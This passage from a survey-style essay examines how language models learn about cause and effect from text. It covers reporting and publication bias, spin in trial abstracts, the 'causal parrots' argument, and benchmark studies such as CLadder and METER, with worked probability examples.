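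Even when the data identify the effect, a mismatch between the simulated worlds and the real one can bias the estimates, as *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes. Predicting a range is one way to show more clearly what the data leave undetermined. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a network to do this, using simulations meant to cover every causal model with discrete variables. For constant restarts, the network's ideal answer would be Manski's range of 7.4% to 81.4%.

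### Where each study gets its interventions

| Study | In training | In the prompt | On the new system at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butkus and Kriegeskorte | Yes, as text about each world | No, only the world's name and a question | No |
| Lampinen and colleagues, five-variable systems | Yes, an expert's experiments | Yes, from the agent's own experiments | Yes |
| Xun, most successful network | Yes | Yes | No |
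| Robertson and colleagues | Yes, simulated | No | No |
| Roy and Parbhoo | Not controlled | No | No, only questions to the model |

Every study that controlled its training data and reported success included interventions in that data. When the model could not experiment on the system in question, the studies made up for this in different ways. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network had already been given thousands of data strings about each world in its questions. Robertson and colleagues rely on the new system resembling their simulations. Lampinen and colleagues' agents needed neither the earlier data nor the resemblance, because they could run the experiment themselves.

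A model trained on ordinary text is at a disadvantage compared with most of these networks. Web text describes many interventions but seldom marks them, whereas Butkus and Kriegeskorte's language put a special word before every value that someone had set. "We restarted it and it recovered" reads the same whether a coin flip or an engineer's hunch decided the restart. The artificial worlds also came from a few families of equations, which a network can learn from many examples, but nobody knows how similar one company's servers are to the systems people describe online.

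In other ways, ordinary text offers more, including explanations, which helped Lampinen and colleagues' agents, and textbooks that discuss confounding by name. A user can also tell a large language model in plain words which figures came from a trial, whereas Xun's networks had a vocabulary of 41 symbols. The Chinchilla experiment is the closest of these to everyday use because the model was trained on ordinary text, but its result depended on worked examples in the prompt.

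Xun's finding about mixed prompts may not hold for large commercial models. An engineer can check a particular case by asking the model for the forecast twice, once with the logs and the trial results and once with the trial results alone. If the trial was sound and adding the logs reverses the direction of the predicted effect, the logs are probably misleading the model.

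## How text misstates how often things happen

A language model can draw the right conclusion from every trial in its prompt and still misjudge how often things go wrong. People write about only a small share of what happens, and they don't choose it at random. A user is more likely to post about a command that wiped a disk than about one that worked as usual, and that post may start a long thread. This reporting bias matters whenever someone asks a consequence predictor for a rate.

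### How selection changes a rate

Let P(y | a) be the real probability of outcome y after action a, and let r(y, a) be the chance that someone writes about a case in which a led to y. If nobody writes about the same case twice, the share of y in the text is

P_text(y | a) = P(y | a) × r(y, a) / Σ_y′ P(y′ | a) × r(y′, a)

Suppose a command fails in 1% of runs, and users post about half of the failures but only one in 200 successes. Of 10,000 runs, 100 fail and 9,900 succeed. The failures produce 50 posts and the successes 49.5, so about half of the posts describe a failure. The size of the distortion depends only on the ratio between the two reporting rates, which is 100 here and raises the odds of failure from 1:99 to 100:99.

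| Real failure rate | Failures in posts, if 10 times likelier to be posted | Failures in posts, if 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% |

If the ratio were the same for every command, the posts would overstate the failure rates, but the order of the commands would still be correct. The ratio probably varies, because a surprising failure is more worth posting about than an expected one. Suppose an experimental command fails in 4% of runs, but because its users expect trouble, they are only 20 times more likely to post about a failure than a success. Failures then make up 45% of its posts, so it looks safer than the command that fails 1% of the time.

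Selection does not bias an action's outcome rate when it depends only on which action was taken. For example, if engineers write about restarts ten times as often as they write about leaving a service alone, regardless of the result, the outage rate among the restarts they describe is still correct.

### Why random assignment does not help

Confounding arises from people's reasons for acting, so the manager drew the wrong conclusion from the restart logs even though they contained every decision. Reporting bias arises from what people record afterwards, and it can occur without confounding. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to restart at each of 10,000 moments, so there is no confounding, and the moments split evenly. Outages follow 480 of the 5,000 restarts and 960 of the 5,000 moments without a restart.

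Now suppose the engineers write up half of the outages that follow a restart, because somebody has to explain the restart, but only a tenth of the other outages and 1% of the quiet moments. Their reports describe about 240 outages and 45 quiet moments after restarts, and 96 outages and 40 quiet moments without one. The outage rate in the reports is therefore 84% after a restart and 70% otherwise. Restarts appear to cause outages, even though they halve the risk and were assigned at random. Publication bias can distort a set of sound experiments in the same way.

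Confounding and selective reporting also need different remedies, and neither remedy fixes the other problem. Logging the hidden trouble would remove the confounding from the original records, while logging every outcome would correct the engineers' selective reports.

### Murders, breaths and plane crashes

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time", and "won the race" six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

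Their figures for crashes allow a rough estimate of the reporting ratio, shown in the last column as each phrase count divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Planes account for 23% of the mentions but only about one in 53,500 crashes. The ratios are approximate because the web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, and one famous crash can produce thousands of mentions. That repetition is part of the problem, though, because a model trained on the pages learns from every mention.

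Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. Writers leave out what their readers already know, a principle that the philosopher Paul Grice identified in conversation, and they favour what readers will find interesting. Even a rare event may go unreported if it isn't interesting. A report on a Californian forest fire will mention the homes it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. The preference for interesting events could also make minor side effects rarer in text than in reality. If a restart logs out a few users who then log in again, probably nobody will write about it.

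### What early language models learned

A language model does more than count phrases, so it might overcome the bias by combining information from many contexts. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested this with three early models. They used published statistics to estimate how often 20 actions and events occur in a person's life, then compared these estimates with the scores the models gave the corresponding verbs in sentences such as "The person is ___".

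A person breathes about 660 million times in a lifetime and has roughly a 0.4% chance of being murdered, yet web text mentioned murder 8.5 times as often as breathing. The ratio was 2.5 in the language model BERT's scores and 9.7 in RoBERTa's. Shwartz and Choi used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure the distance from the real frequencies across all 20 actions. The divergence was 2.94 for the text counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were less accurate than the text counts. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores are not meant to be frequencies, although researchers often use them to judge plausibility.

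Models were also asked to continue descriptions of events, which is closer to predicting consequences. Given a description of a man turning on a faucet, the largest GPT-2 model produced "water gushed out of the sink" with one method of choosing words and "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere" with another.

Colour is easier to check than the frequency of events. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked people to rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with the predictions of text-only models. The predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the colour counts in text, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with the ratings. Text was least likely to mention the colour of objects that have one typical colour,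 such as carrots.

Models trained on images as well as text did better than text-only models. One of them, CLIP, was trained on captioned images. A small network trained to predict the ratings of 311 objects from CLIP's internal features reached a correlation of 0.64 on new objects, compared with about 0.55 for the best text-only models. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to shape, material and size. Models trained with images again did better, though some bias remained, and larger models were no better than smaller ones.

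### What improved with scale

Those models were small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) repeated the colour test with GPT-3 and PaLM, using prompts such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For objects with one typical colour, picking the colour that appears most often beside the object's name in Google Books is right 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on these objects rose from 19.7% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 82.3% for the largest, and from 53.0% to 80.8% for PaLM. Across all 521 objects, PaLM's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66 with model size, while its correlation with text counts fell slightly.

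Large models can therefore recover some facts that simple counts misrepresent. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer passages may state an object's typical colour, or that the models may have learned what "most" implies. In either case, the text contained the answer and the larger models were better at using it. Bananas are a favourable case because people all over the world describe the same fruit, but a particular company's deployment command may appear in only a few posts, none of which includes its success rate.

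Scale helps less when the information is scarce. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.2% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images, describe what comes before or after the scene, and 0.1% mention what is absent from it. Someone who posts a picture of a boy throwing a ball has no reason to add that the ball will fall. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time order, open models that combine images and text scored 54 percentage points below people on average. More data and larger models did not produce these skills by default. The tests measured reasoning skills rather than event rates, but models that predict consequences also depend on records of what happened next and what didn't happen.

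In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. In one set, swapping the nouns made the event impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models assigned the possible event a higher probability in 93–98% of pairs. In another set, the swap only made the event unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models were right in 74–84% of these pairs, compared with 95% for people. Larger models did better on this set, but even one with 30 billion parameters was less accurate than people.

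Reporting bias could explain the gap, since people often write about unlikely events and almost never about impossible ones. Kauf and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Another possible explanation is that the impossible sentences break a simple rule of word use, since only living things can buy something. The models' scores also depended on features such as word frequency and sentence length. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports in its subtitle that model predictions "do not reliably differentiate impossible from improbable events", which casts doubt on models' ability to do even the easier half of the task.

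### What can be corrected

An analyst who knows the reporting ratio can correct the bias by dividing the odds in the text by that ratio. In the first example, dividing 100:99 by 100 gives the true odds of 1:99. But analysts rarely know the ratio. If it could be anywhere from 20 to 500, the posts are consistent with failure rates from 4.8% down to 0.2%. With no limits on the ratio, the posts are consistent with any failure rate strictly between 0% and 100%, so the rate is not identified.

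Some sentences reveal what usually happens without stating it. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Shwartz and Choi tried to use this pattern to help models choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, but accuracy fell for four of the five models, apparently because those models handled negation badly.

Better records are a more dependable remedy. A camera captures a banana's colour whether or not the photographer finds it interesting, and a program can likewise log every run of a command. Suppose a complete log of 1,000 runs contains 10 failures. If future runs resemble these, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.5% to 1.8%, a much narrower range than the posts allow.

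People can also supply missing information when asked. Kamath and colleagues found that caption writers given more detailed instructions mentioned counts and spatial relations two to three times as often. A company could require a short report after every software run, including the successful ones. Asking people to estimate a failure rate from memory is less reliable because they give too much weight to dramatic and recent events, according to the summary of psychological research in *CogBias* (2026).

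No adjustment works for an outcome that nobody records. If a command occasionally corrupts an old backup and nobody opens the backup, r is zero for that outcome. The corruption's share of the text is zero whether it happens in one run in a million or one in ten, so there is nothing to reweight. Someone would have to check the backups to find the rate, because an ordinary log would list those runs as successes.

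### Asking how often an action goes wrong

The probability a user gets from a language model also depends on how they extract it. One method is to give the model the words "I ran the command and it" and compare the probabilities of "worked" and "failed". According to *Express Your Doubts* (2025), probabilities obtained without an instruction reflect the real frequencies of events only if the distribution of language is unbiased. For the command that fails 1% of the time, a model that matched the posts perfectly would give a failure probability of about 50%.

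Asking a model "Will the command work?" and reading off the probability of "yes" creates a different problem. The paper notes that a model's response to a question reflects the best answer, which is generally not the same as how often each outcome happens. If a command works 99% of the time, "yes" is the best single answer, so a model could give it a probability close to 100%, which would obscure the 1% chance of failure.

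The user can also ask for the failure rate as a number. The model could then draw on manuals and published failure counts, and allow for people posting mostly about problems, so its estimate might not repeat the bias. Checking whether it does requires complete records. None of these studies compared a model's estimated rates of failure or side effects with the real ones, and most of the models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so the studies don't show how large the error is in current systems.

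This error could lead a company to block commands that rarely fail and allow ones that do damage. Suppose the company blocks any action with a predicted failure rate above 5%, and its predictor repeats the failure rates found in posts, where failures are 100 times more likely to appear than successes. The company would block any command that actually fails more than about once in 1,900 runs. It could also allow the command that corrupts old backups, because no post mentions the damage.

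## Reports of experiments as second-hand knowledge of interventions

Suppose that for a month a company flips a coin to decide whether to restart a server, then reports that outages followed 9.6% of the times it restarted and 19.2% of the times it did not. A language model can learn the effect of this intervention from the report without ever having restarted a server.

Pearl came to accept this point. He told Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* quotes him as saying that the restrictions of his causal hierarchy no longer hold when the data are text, because text may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals.

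### From the trial to the sentence

A one-sentence summary can leave out most of what an experiment established. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a trial that compared two breast cancer drugs, masked as treatment A and comparator B, in 400 patients. A reader might reduce the abstract to "treatment A works for breast cancer".

| | What the trial measured | What the sentence suggests |
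|---|---|---|
| Population | Postmenopausal women whose advanced cancer had progressed despite hormone treatment | Anyone with breast cancer |
| Comparison | Another drug | No treatment |
| Main outcome | Time until the cancer progressed | Recovery or survival |
| Uncertainty | A rate of progression between 26% lower and 14% higher | A definite benefit |
| Duration | A median of 16.8 months of follow-up | No time limit |

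The masked abstract doesn't give the dose either, and an effect at one dose may not occur at another.

Some figures in a trial report don't measure an effect of the intervention. For example, among the patients who responded to treatment, the response lasted a median of 19.0 months with treatment A and 10.8 months with comparator B. The trial assigned patients to the drugs at random, but the responders were not a random subset of each group. If the drugs work in different kinds of patient, the two groups of responders differ in more than their treatment, which may explain part of the gap.

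### Carrying a result to a new setting

Even a complete report describes only the place where the experiment happened. In the restart example, the service was in trouble 20% of the time. If a second company's service is in trouble half the time, the outage rate there under each policy is

P_new(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_t P(Y | do(A=a), T=t) × P_new(T=t)

Always restarting gives an outage risk of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%, and never restarting gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 4% = 42%. Restarts still halve the risk, but they now prevent 21 outages per 100 moments instead of 9.6.

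This calculation requires the second company's share of troubled services and the first company's results with and without trouble, which the published sentence leaves out. It also assumes that a restart has the same effect on a troubled service at both companies. If the trouble was leaking memory at the first company and is a failing disk at the second, the assumption is false, and a reader couldn't tell this from the trial report alone.

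Language models adjust their causal answers to the setting. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, give the example that rain may cause flooding during a monsoon in an area with poor drainage, but not during a drizzle in an area with good drainage. They had GPT-4o write scenarios that strengthened or weakened such relations, and human annotators largely agreed with its labels. GPT-4o then affirmed 69% of one set of relations without a scenario, 92% with a strengthening scenario and 27% with a weakening one. These were yes-or-no answers, though, and a decision often depends on the size of the effect.

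### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that language models merely recite causal facts from their training text. A scientist can work out from measurements that higher altitude lowers temperature, while a language model can get the same answer from a Wikipedia article. In their view, only learning from the measurements amounts to understanding.

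They illustrate the argument with a well-known correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel laureates, which national wealth plausibly explains. In their simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and an independent 50% chance of having many laureates, while the other countries have neither. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making every country eat more chocolate would leave the share with many laureates at a quarter. One can't infer this from the national statistics alone, but one can from a text stating that wealth causes both.

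Zečević and colleagues call the process that produces such texts a "meta" structural causal model, meaning a model whose observational data contain answers to interventional questions about another model. They describe this as a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem, because the causal assumptions the theorem requires are part of the data. They conjecture that a language model gives the right causal answer only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it minimised the training error.

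Zečević and colleagues don't claim to have proved this. A proof would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that they were the best answers by the training objective, which the researchers consider infeasible or extremely difficult. They tested only whether models give the expected facts. GPT-3's answers about one causal graph changed markedly with the wording of the question. When the researchers matched questions to entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, the predictions were reliable for some facts found there, such as smoking causing cancer, but unreliable elsewhere. They conclude that the models were weak parrots, meaning that they failed to reproduce much of what was presumably in their training data.

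For well-studied actions, a consequence predictor may only need to recite known results. Zečević and colleagues count a model as causal for a given question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever that fact came from. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that the patterns in scientific text reflect real causal structure because the writers understand that structure.

This reply is much weaker for unfamiliar actions. Separate trials of two drugs don't establish what the drugs do together. Pearl similarly says in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* that a reinforcement learning program without a causal model can't infer the result of doing two actions together from having tried each separately. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on causal questions written from text too recent for their training data. The models did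 worse on these than on older questions, which the paper attributes mainly to the text being new.

Recitation alone can't explain every success, however. Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about causal chains among invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, and it got all six questions right. Its training text could hardly have contained those facts, though it surely contained the rule that a cause of a cause is usually a cause. The prompt also supplied the links in each chain. A model may have no such links to reason from when nobody has tried an action.

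### How often a model has read the answer

If models recall causal facts, they should do better on those that appear more often in their training text. Feng and colleagues tested this on OLMo and BLOOM, two language models whose training text is public. They grouped causal relations by frequency and compared each group's average accuracy. In OLMo's text, for example, "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and the reverse claim 99 times. OLMo's accuracy on one set of tasks correlated with frequency at 0.85. For BLOOM, on another set, the correlation was only 0.01, although accuracy still tended to be higher in the more frequent groups.

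These correlations could be confounded, because people may write more about relations that are easy to guess. Feng and colleagues therefore ran an experiment. They invented 100 causal relations between nonexistent things, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", and inserted statements of them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. After further training on these documents, OLMo's accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. Because the words are meaningless, the model could have learned the relations only from the inserted statements. When the correct statement appeared 1,000 times, adding reversed or negated versions made the model less likely to affirm it.

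A model's confidence in a claim may therefore partly reflect how often people repeat it, regardless of the evidence. The model could trust a popular belief more than a careful trial that only one paper reports. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on causal text from The Pile, a large public training collection, than on text they had not seen. It cites research in which reliable memorisation took at least 100 repetitions.

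Well-known test questions may be easier to recall. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct widely used causal graphs, and its results cast doubt on using those graphs to test reasoning. By contrast, *DMCD* (2026), which presents a method that uses a language model to find causal graphs, reports no evidence that memorised graphs explain its results.

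### Results that never reach print

A model can't learn from an experiment that nobody wrote up. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the resulting distortion with the null result gap:

Δ = P(C(h)=1 | h ∈ L) − P(h ∈ T | h ∈ L)

L is the published literature, and T is the set of hypotheses that are true or replicate successfully. C(h) is 1 if the literature presents hypothesis h as successful. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful but only 36% are true or replicate, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. A reader who believed every positive report would overestimate that share by 56 percentage points.

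The 36% is the share of 100 psychology studies whose results other researchers could replicate, while the 92% is an assumption. Chauhan treats the result, and the estimates of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, as rough order-of-magnitude figures. Unpublished null results are only one cause of the gap. Small samples and flexible analysis also produce positive findings that don't replicate, and a replication can fail even when the original finding is true.

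In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) cites more direct evidence on selection from a comparison of 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format that guarantees publication whatever the result. The results were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Part of the difference may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses. Lee expects models trained on journals to overestimate how often experiments succeed and proposes testing this on completed clinical trials, but has not run the test.

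Chauhan also argues that automated research systems enlarge the distortion when they search for papers, summarise them and judge the results. The factors for these stages (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) multiply to 2.18, but Chauhan assumed them rather than measuring them in a working system.

### Spin and causal wording

Published trial reports can also mislead through spin, which is reporting that overstates a treatment's benefits. In one breast cancer trial, the drugs did not differ significantly on the main outcome, yet the researchers concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator. A version rewritten without spin concludes that it was "not more effective". Yun and colleagues cite earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts in a sample of trials with no significant main result.

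Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, one with spin and one without, and asked how beneficial each treatment was on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than the 0.71 points it had added to human experts' ratings in an earlier study. The models also passed spin on when they wrote summaries for the public. Three models rated these summaries and scored those based on spun abstracts 2.5 to 4.3 points higher on average.

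Some difference in ratings may be reasonable, because a rewritten abstract can contain new facts. The rewritten abstract for the breast cancer trial, for example, adds that 35.4% of patients on treatment A had died, compared with 33.5% on the comparator. But the human experts who judged the same pairs changed their ratings much less. Even models that detected spin with over 80% accuracy reacted more strongly to it than the experts did. Suitable prompts reduced the effect. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

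Summaries can also omit the limits of a finding. Chauhan cites research by Peters and Chin-Yee in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26–73% of cases.

Causal wording in observational papers creates a different risk. An analyst of the original restart logs might write "restarts increase outages" after finding only that outages follow restarts more often. Without the paper's description of its methods, this sentence looks just like the conclusion of an experiment. A search for "A causes B", such as Feng and colleagues used, finds both kinds of claim, so counting phrases doesn't distinguish them. A user who gets such a claim from a model needs to find out what kind of study it came from.

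### Weighing several results

Forecasts often have to combine results from related experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) test how well language models do this, using published biological data. Each question states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees up to 16 results from related studies, but not the result that settles the question, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The questions come from three fields. Two are experimental and cover the effects of drugs on genes and the effects of disabling genes. The third is observational and links natural genetic variants to human traits.

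Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 ranked the true one higher about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But neither model's probabilities had a significantly better Brier score (the average squared error of a probability) than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. Both models' probabilities tended to be too low. Half of the hypotheses were true by design, and telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

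The models also revised their probabilities too much in response to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's odds with the change that the outcomes justified. On their scale, 1 is the right amount and lower values mean overreaction. Qwen3, an open model, scored 0.13 when it answered without reasoning first. At that score, evidence that moves the model from 50% to 90% should move it only to about 57%. The two commercial models also overreacted, but less. This measure compares cases with similar starting probabilities, so the models' low initial estimates don't explain the result.

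Training Qwen3 on such questions helped considerably. One version reached a Brier score of 0.177, and another scored 0.89 on the overreaction scale. When a program used a trained version's probabilities to choose which result to reveal first, it gained 0.155 bits of information. When a language model picked the result directly, the gain was at most 0.062 bits.

Much of this skill did not carry over to unfamiliar fields. After training on two fields, a model kept 70% of its improvement in Brier score when tested on drug effects, but only 26% on genetic variants. Its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, perhaps because half of the hypotheses were true in every field, but it lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. The test used short, structured summaries, so it doesn't show how well models weigh evidence in papers that contain spin or omit failed experiments.

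## Benchmarks of causal and counterfactual questions

Researchers often test trained language models on cause and effect with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with agreed answers or grading rules. Benchmarks let them grade thousands of answers without running an experiment. A high score is not evidence that a model can forecast the effects of actions unless the questions require the same skills.

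### Early tests

The simplest questions concern a single cause and effect. In one item from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the model reads "Lava flowed from the volcano" and picks the cause from two options. Anyone who knows about volcanoes can answer this without data. *LMPriors* (2022) tested such knowledge on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a standard collection of paired measurements. A method that used only the numbers found the direction of causation 58.7% of the time, while a language model that read descriptions of the variables was right 83.5% of the time. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported high scores on familiar pairs in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). These scores fit the causal parrots argument, because a model can get them by recalling what people have written about the variables.

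Zhijing Jin and colleagues built CLadder (2023) to test formal reasoning instead. Their program draws up a causal graph with probabilities, describes them in words and computes the answer to a yes-or-no question. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) reproduces an item with these figures:

| | Patients not assigned the drug | Patients assigned the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low cholesterol | 71% | 76% |
| Has a sister | 48% | 8% |

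One question in CLadder is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. The scenario makes no medical sense, but drug assignment can serve as an instrument if it affects cholesterol only by changing who has a sister. Assignment lowers the share of patients with a sister by 40 percentage points and raises the share with low cholesterol by 5 points. Having a sister therefore reduces the chance of low cholesterol by 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points, so the answer is no. GPT-4 scored 62% on CLadder in 2023, compared with about 50% for guessing.

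*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a benchmark whose questions contain no numbers. Each question lists the correlations among up to six variables and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. With no hidden variables, the only graph that fits has arrows from A and B into C, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B also correlate with each other, and no pair becomes independent given the third variable, several graphs fit and the claim is invalid. To answer correctly, a model has to check whether the claim holds in every graph that fits the correlations.

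All 17 models in the Corr2Cause study performed close to chance. Fine-tuning helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the claims. This result is now mainly of historical interest. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues improved the scores of five models by prompting them through a standard algorithm one sub-question at a time, and the gains persisted after renaming and rewording. Roy and Parbhoo later got a large gain from a similar method. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle hidden confounders, because every Corr2Cause item states that there are none.

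### Replacing the names

A model could answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" correctly from prior knowledge, without using any of the probabilities in the question. To find out how much models rely on this knowledge, Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂ and left the numbers unchanged. The table gives average accuracy.

| Models and questions | Original names | Placeholders |
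|---|---|---|
| Five small models, observational | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Five small models, interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Five small models, counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| Nine larger models, interventional | 64.2% | 57.5% |

The small models' accuracy fell by 7.6 points on interventional questions and 2.7 on counterfactual ones. The drop was largest on questions about an action's average effect, and on topics such as vaccines and smoking, where people already have strong beliefs about causes. On the sister question, for example, Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered no with 98.8% confidence, perhaps because the idea is absurd, but answered yes with 54.7% confidence when the question used placeholders.

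Yu and Zhou argue that difficulty did not increase in general, because accuracy on observational questions did not drop. But the models were already at chance on those questions, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

The placeholders also damaged some questions. In one published example, the premise gives the probability of freckles under the name X₃, but the final question is about X₂. In another, the premise still says "drink coffee" while the question has become "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some phrases became ungrammatical, but argue that this can't be the main cause of the drop because the drop varied by topic and type of question.

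The part of CLadder that already uses made-up words is a better test because its sentences are intact. The small models were near chance there even before the replacement. Two of them gave answers that barely depended on the question: Qwen2.5-7B answered no every time, and Mistral-7B answered yes 92% of the time. This supports Yu and Zhou's view that these models depended on familiar names.

The larger models had 70 billion to about a trillion parameters and included DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Their average drop of 6.7 points suggests that size alone doesn't remove the problem. However, Yu and Zhou told them to give only the answer, so they had to do the arithmetic without writing out the steps. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3.2 points, though about 20% of its responses contained no usable answer. The study did not include closed commercial models.

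Yu and Zhou report much larger drops on two sets of everyday questions. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks what would have happened in altered situations, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, which asks about ordinary causes and effects. These drops are poor evidence of weak causal reasoning, because neither benchmark supplies a causal graph and the researchers replaced every noun in these tests. If "The glass fell on the stone" becomes "X₁ fell on X₂", even a person can't tell whether anything broke.

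### A shortcut through CLadder

Newer models do much better on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that current reasoning models regularly score over 90%, but also that many of the questions have an easy solution. Questions about an action's average effect often begin by giving the outcome's probability without the action and with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer.

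The manager made the same mistaken comparison in the restart example, which made restarts look harmful. In CLadder, confounding rarely reverses the answer, so a model that confuses conditioning with intervening can still do well on these questions. Confounding does reverse the answer to the sister question, where the shortcut compares 71% with 76% and gives yes. Qwen2.5-14B also answered yes after the names were removed.

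Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions. It was right 87% of the time. They also fine-tuned four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder and had scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000.

Finally, Clarke and colleagues removed the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from CLadder's questions. Without this information, the questions no longer have a single correct answer in theory, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its data in their training text.

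The removal test is good evidence that a high score doesn't require use of the stated graph. It is weaker evidence that the models learned a shortcut from CLadder itself, because a capable reader could often guess the missing graph from the probabilities that remain. For example, if a question gives separate outage rates for troubled and healthy services, then the share of services in trouble, a reader would probably guess that they should average over whether a service is in trouble. Clarke and colleagues also can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they can show only that exposure to CLadder is likely.

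### Three questions about one passage

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 4,145 short passages with three multiple-choice questions, each at a different causal level. In one example, a blocked artery has cut off part of a patient's blood supply, and the damage to his heart has grown over four hours without treatment. The passage also describes a procedure that reopens blocked vessels. The model has to say what caused the loss of blood supply (discovery), what would happen if doctors performed the procedure (intervention), and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage (counterfactual). The scores below are for models given no worked examples.

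| | Discovery | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

All three questions use the same passage, so differences between passages can't explain the decline. People's accuracy fell by less than 5 points between discovery and counterfactual questions, so faulty questions probably don't explain GPT-5's 21-point drop. Worked examples helped somewhat, raising Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

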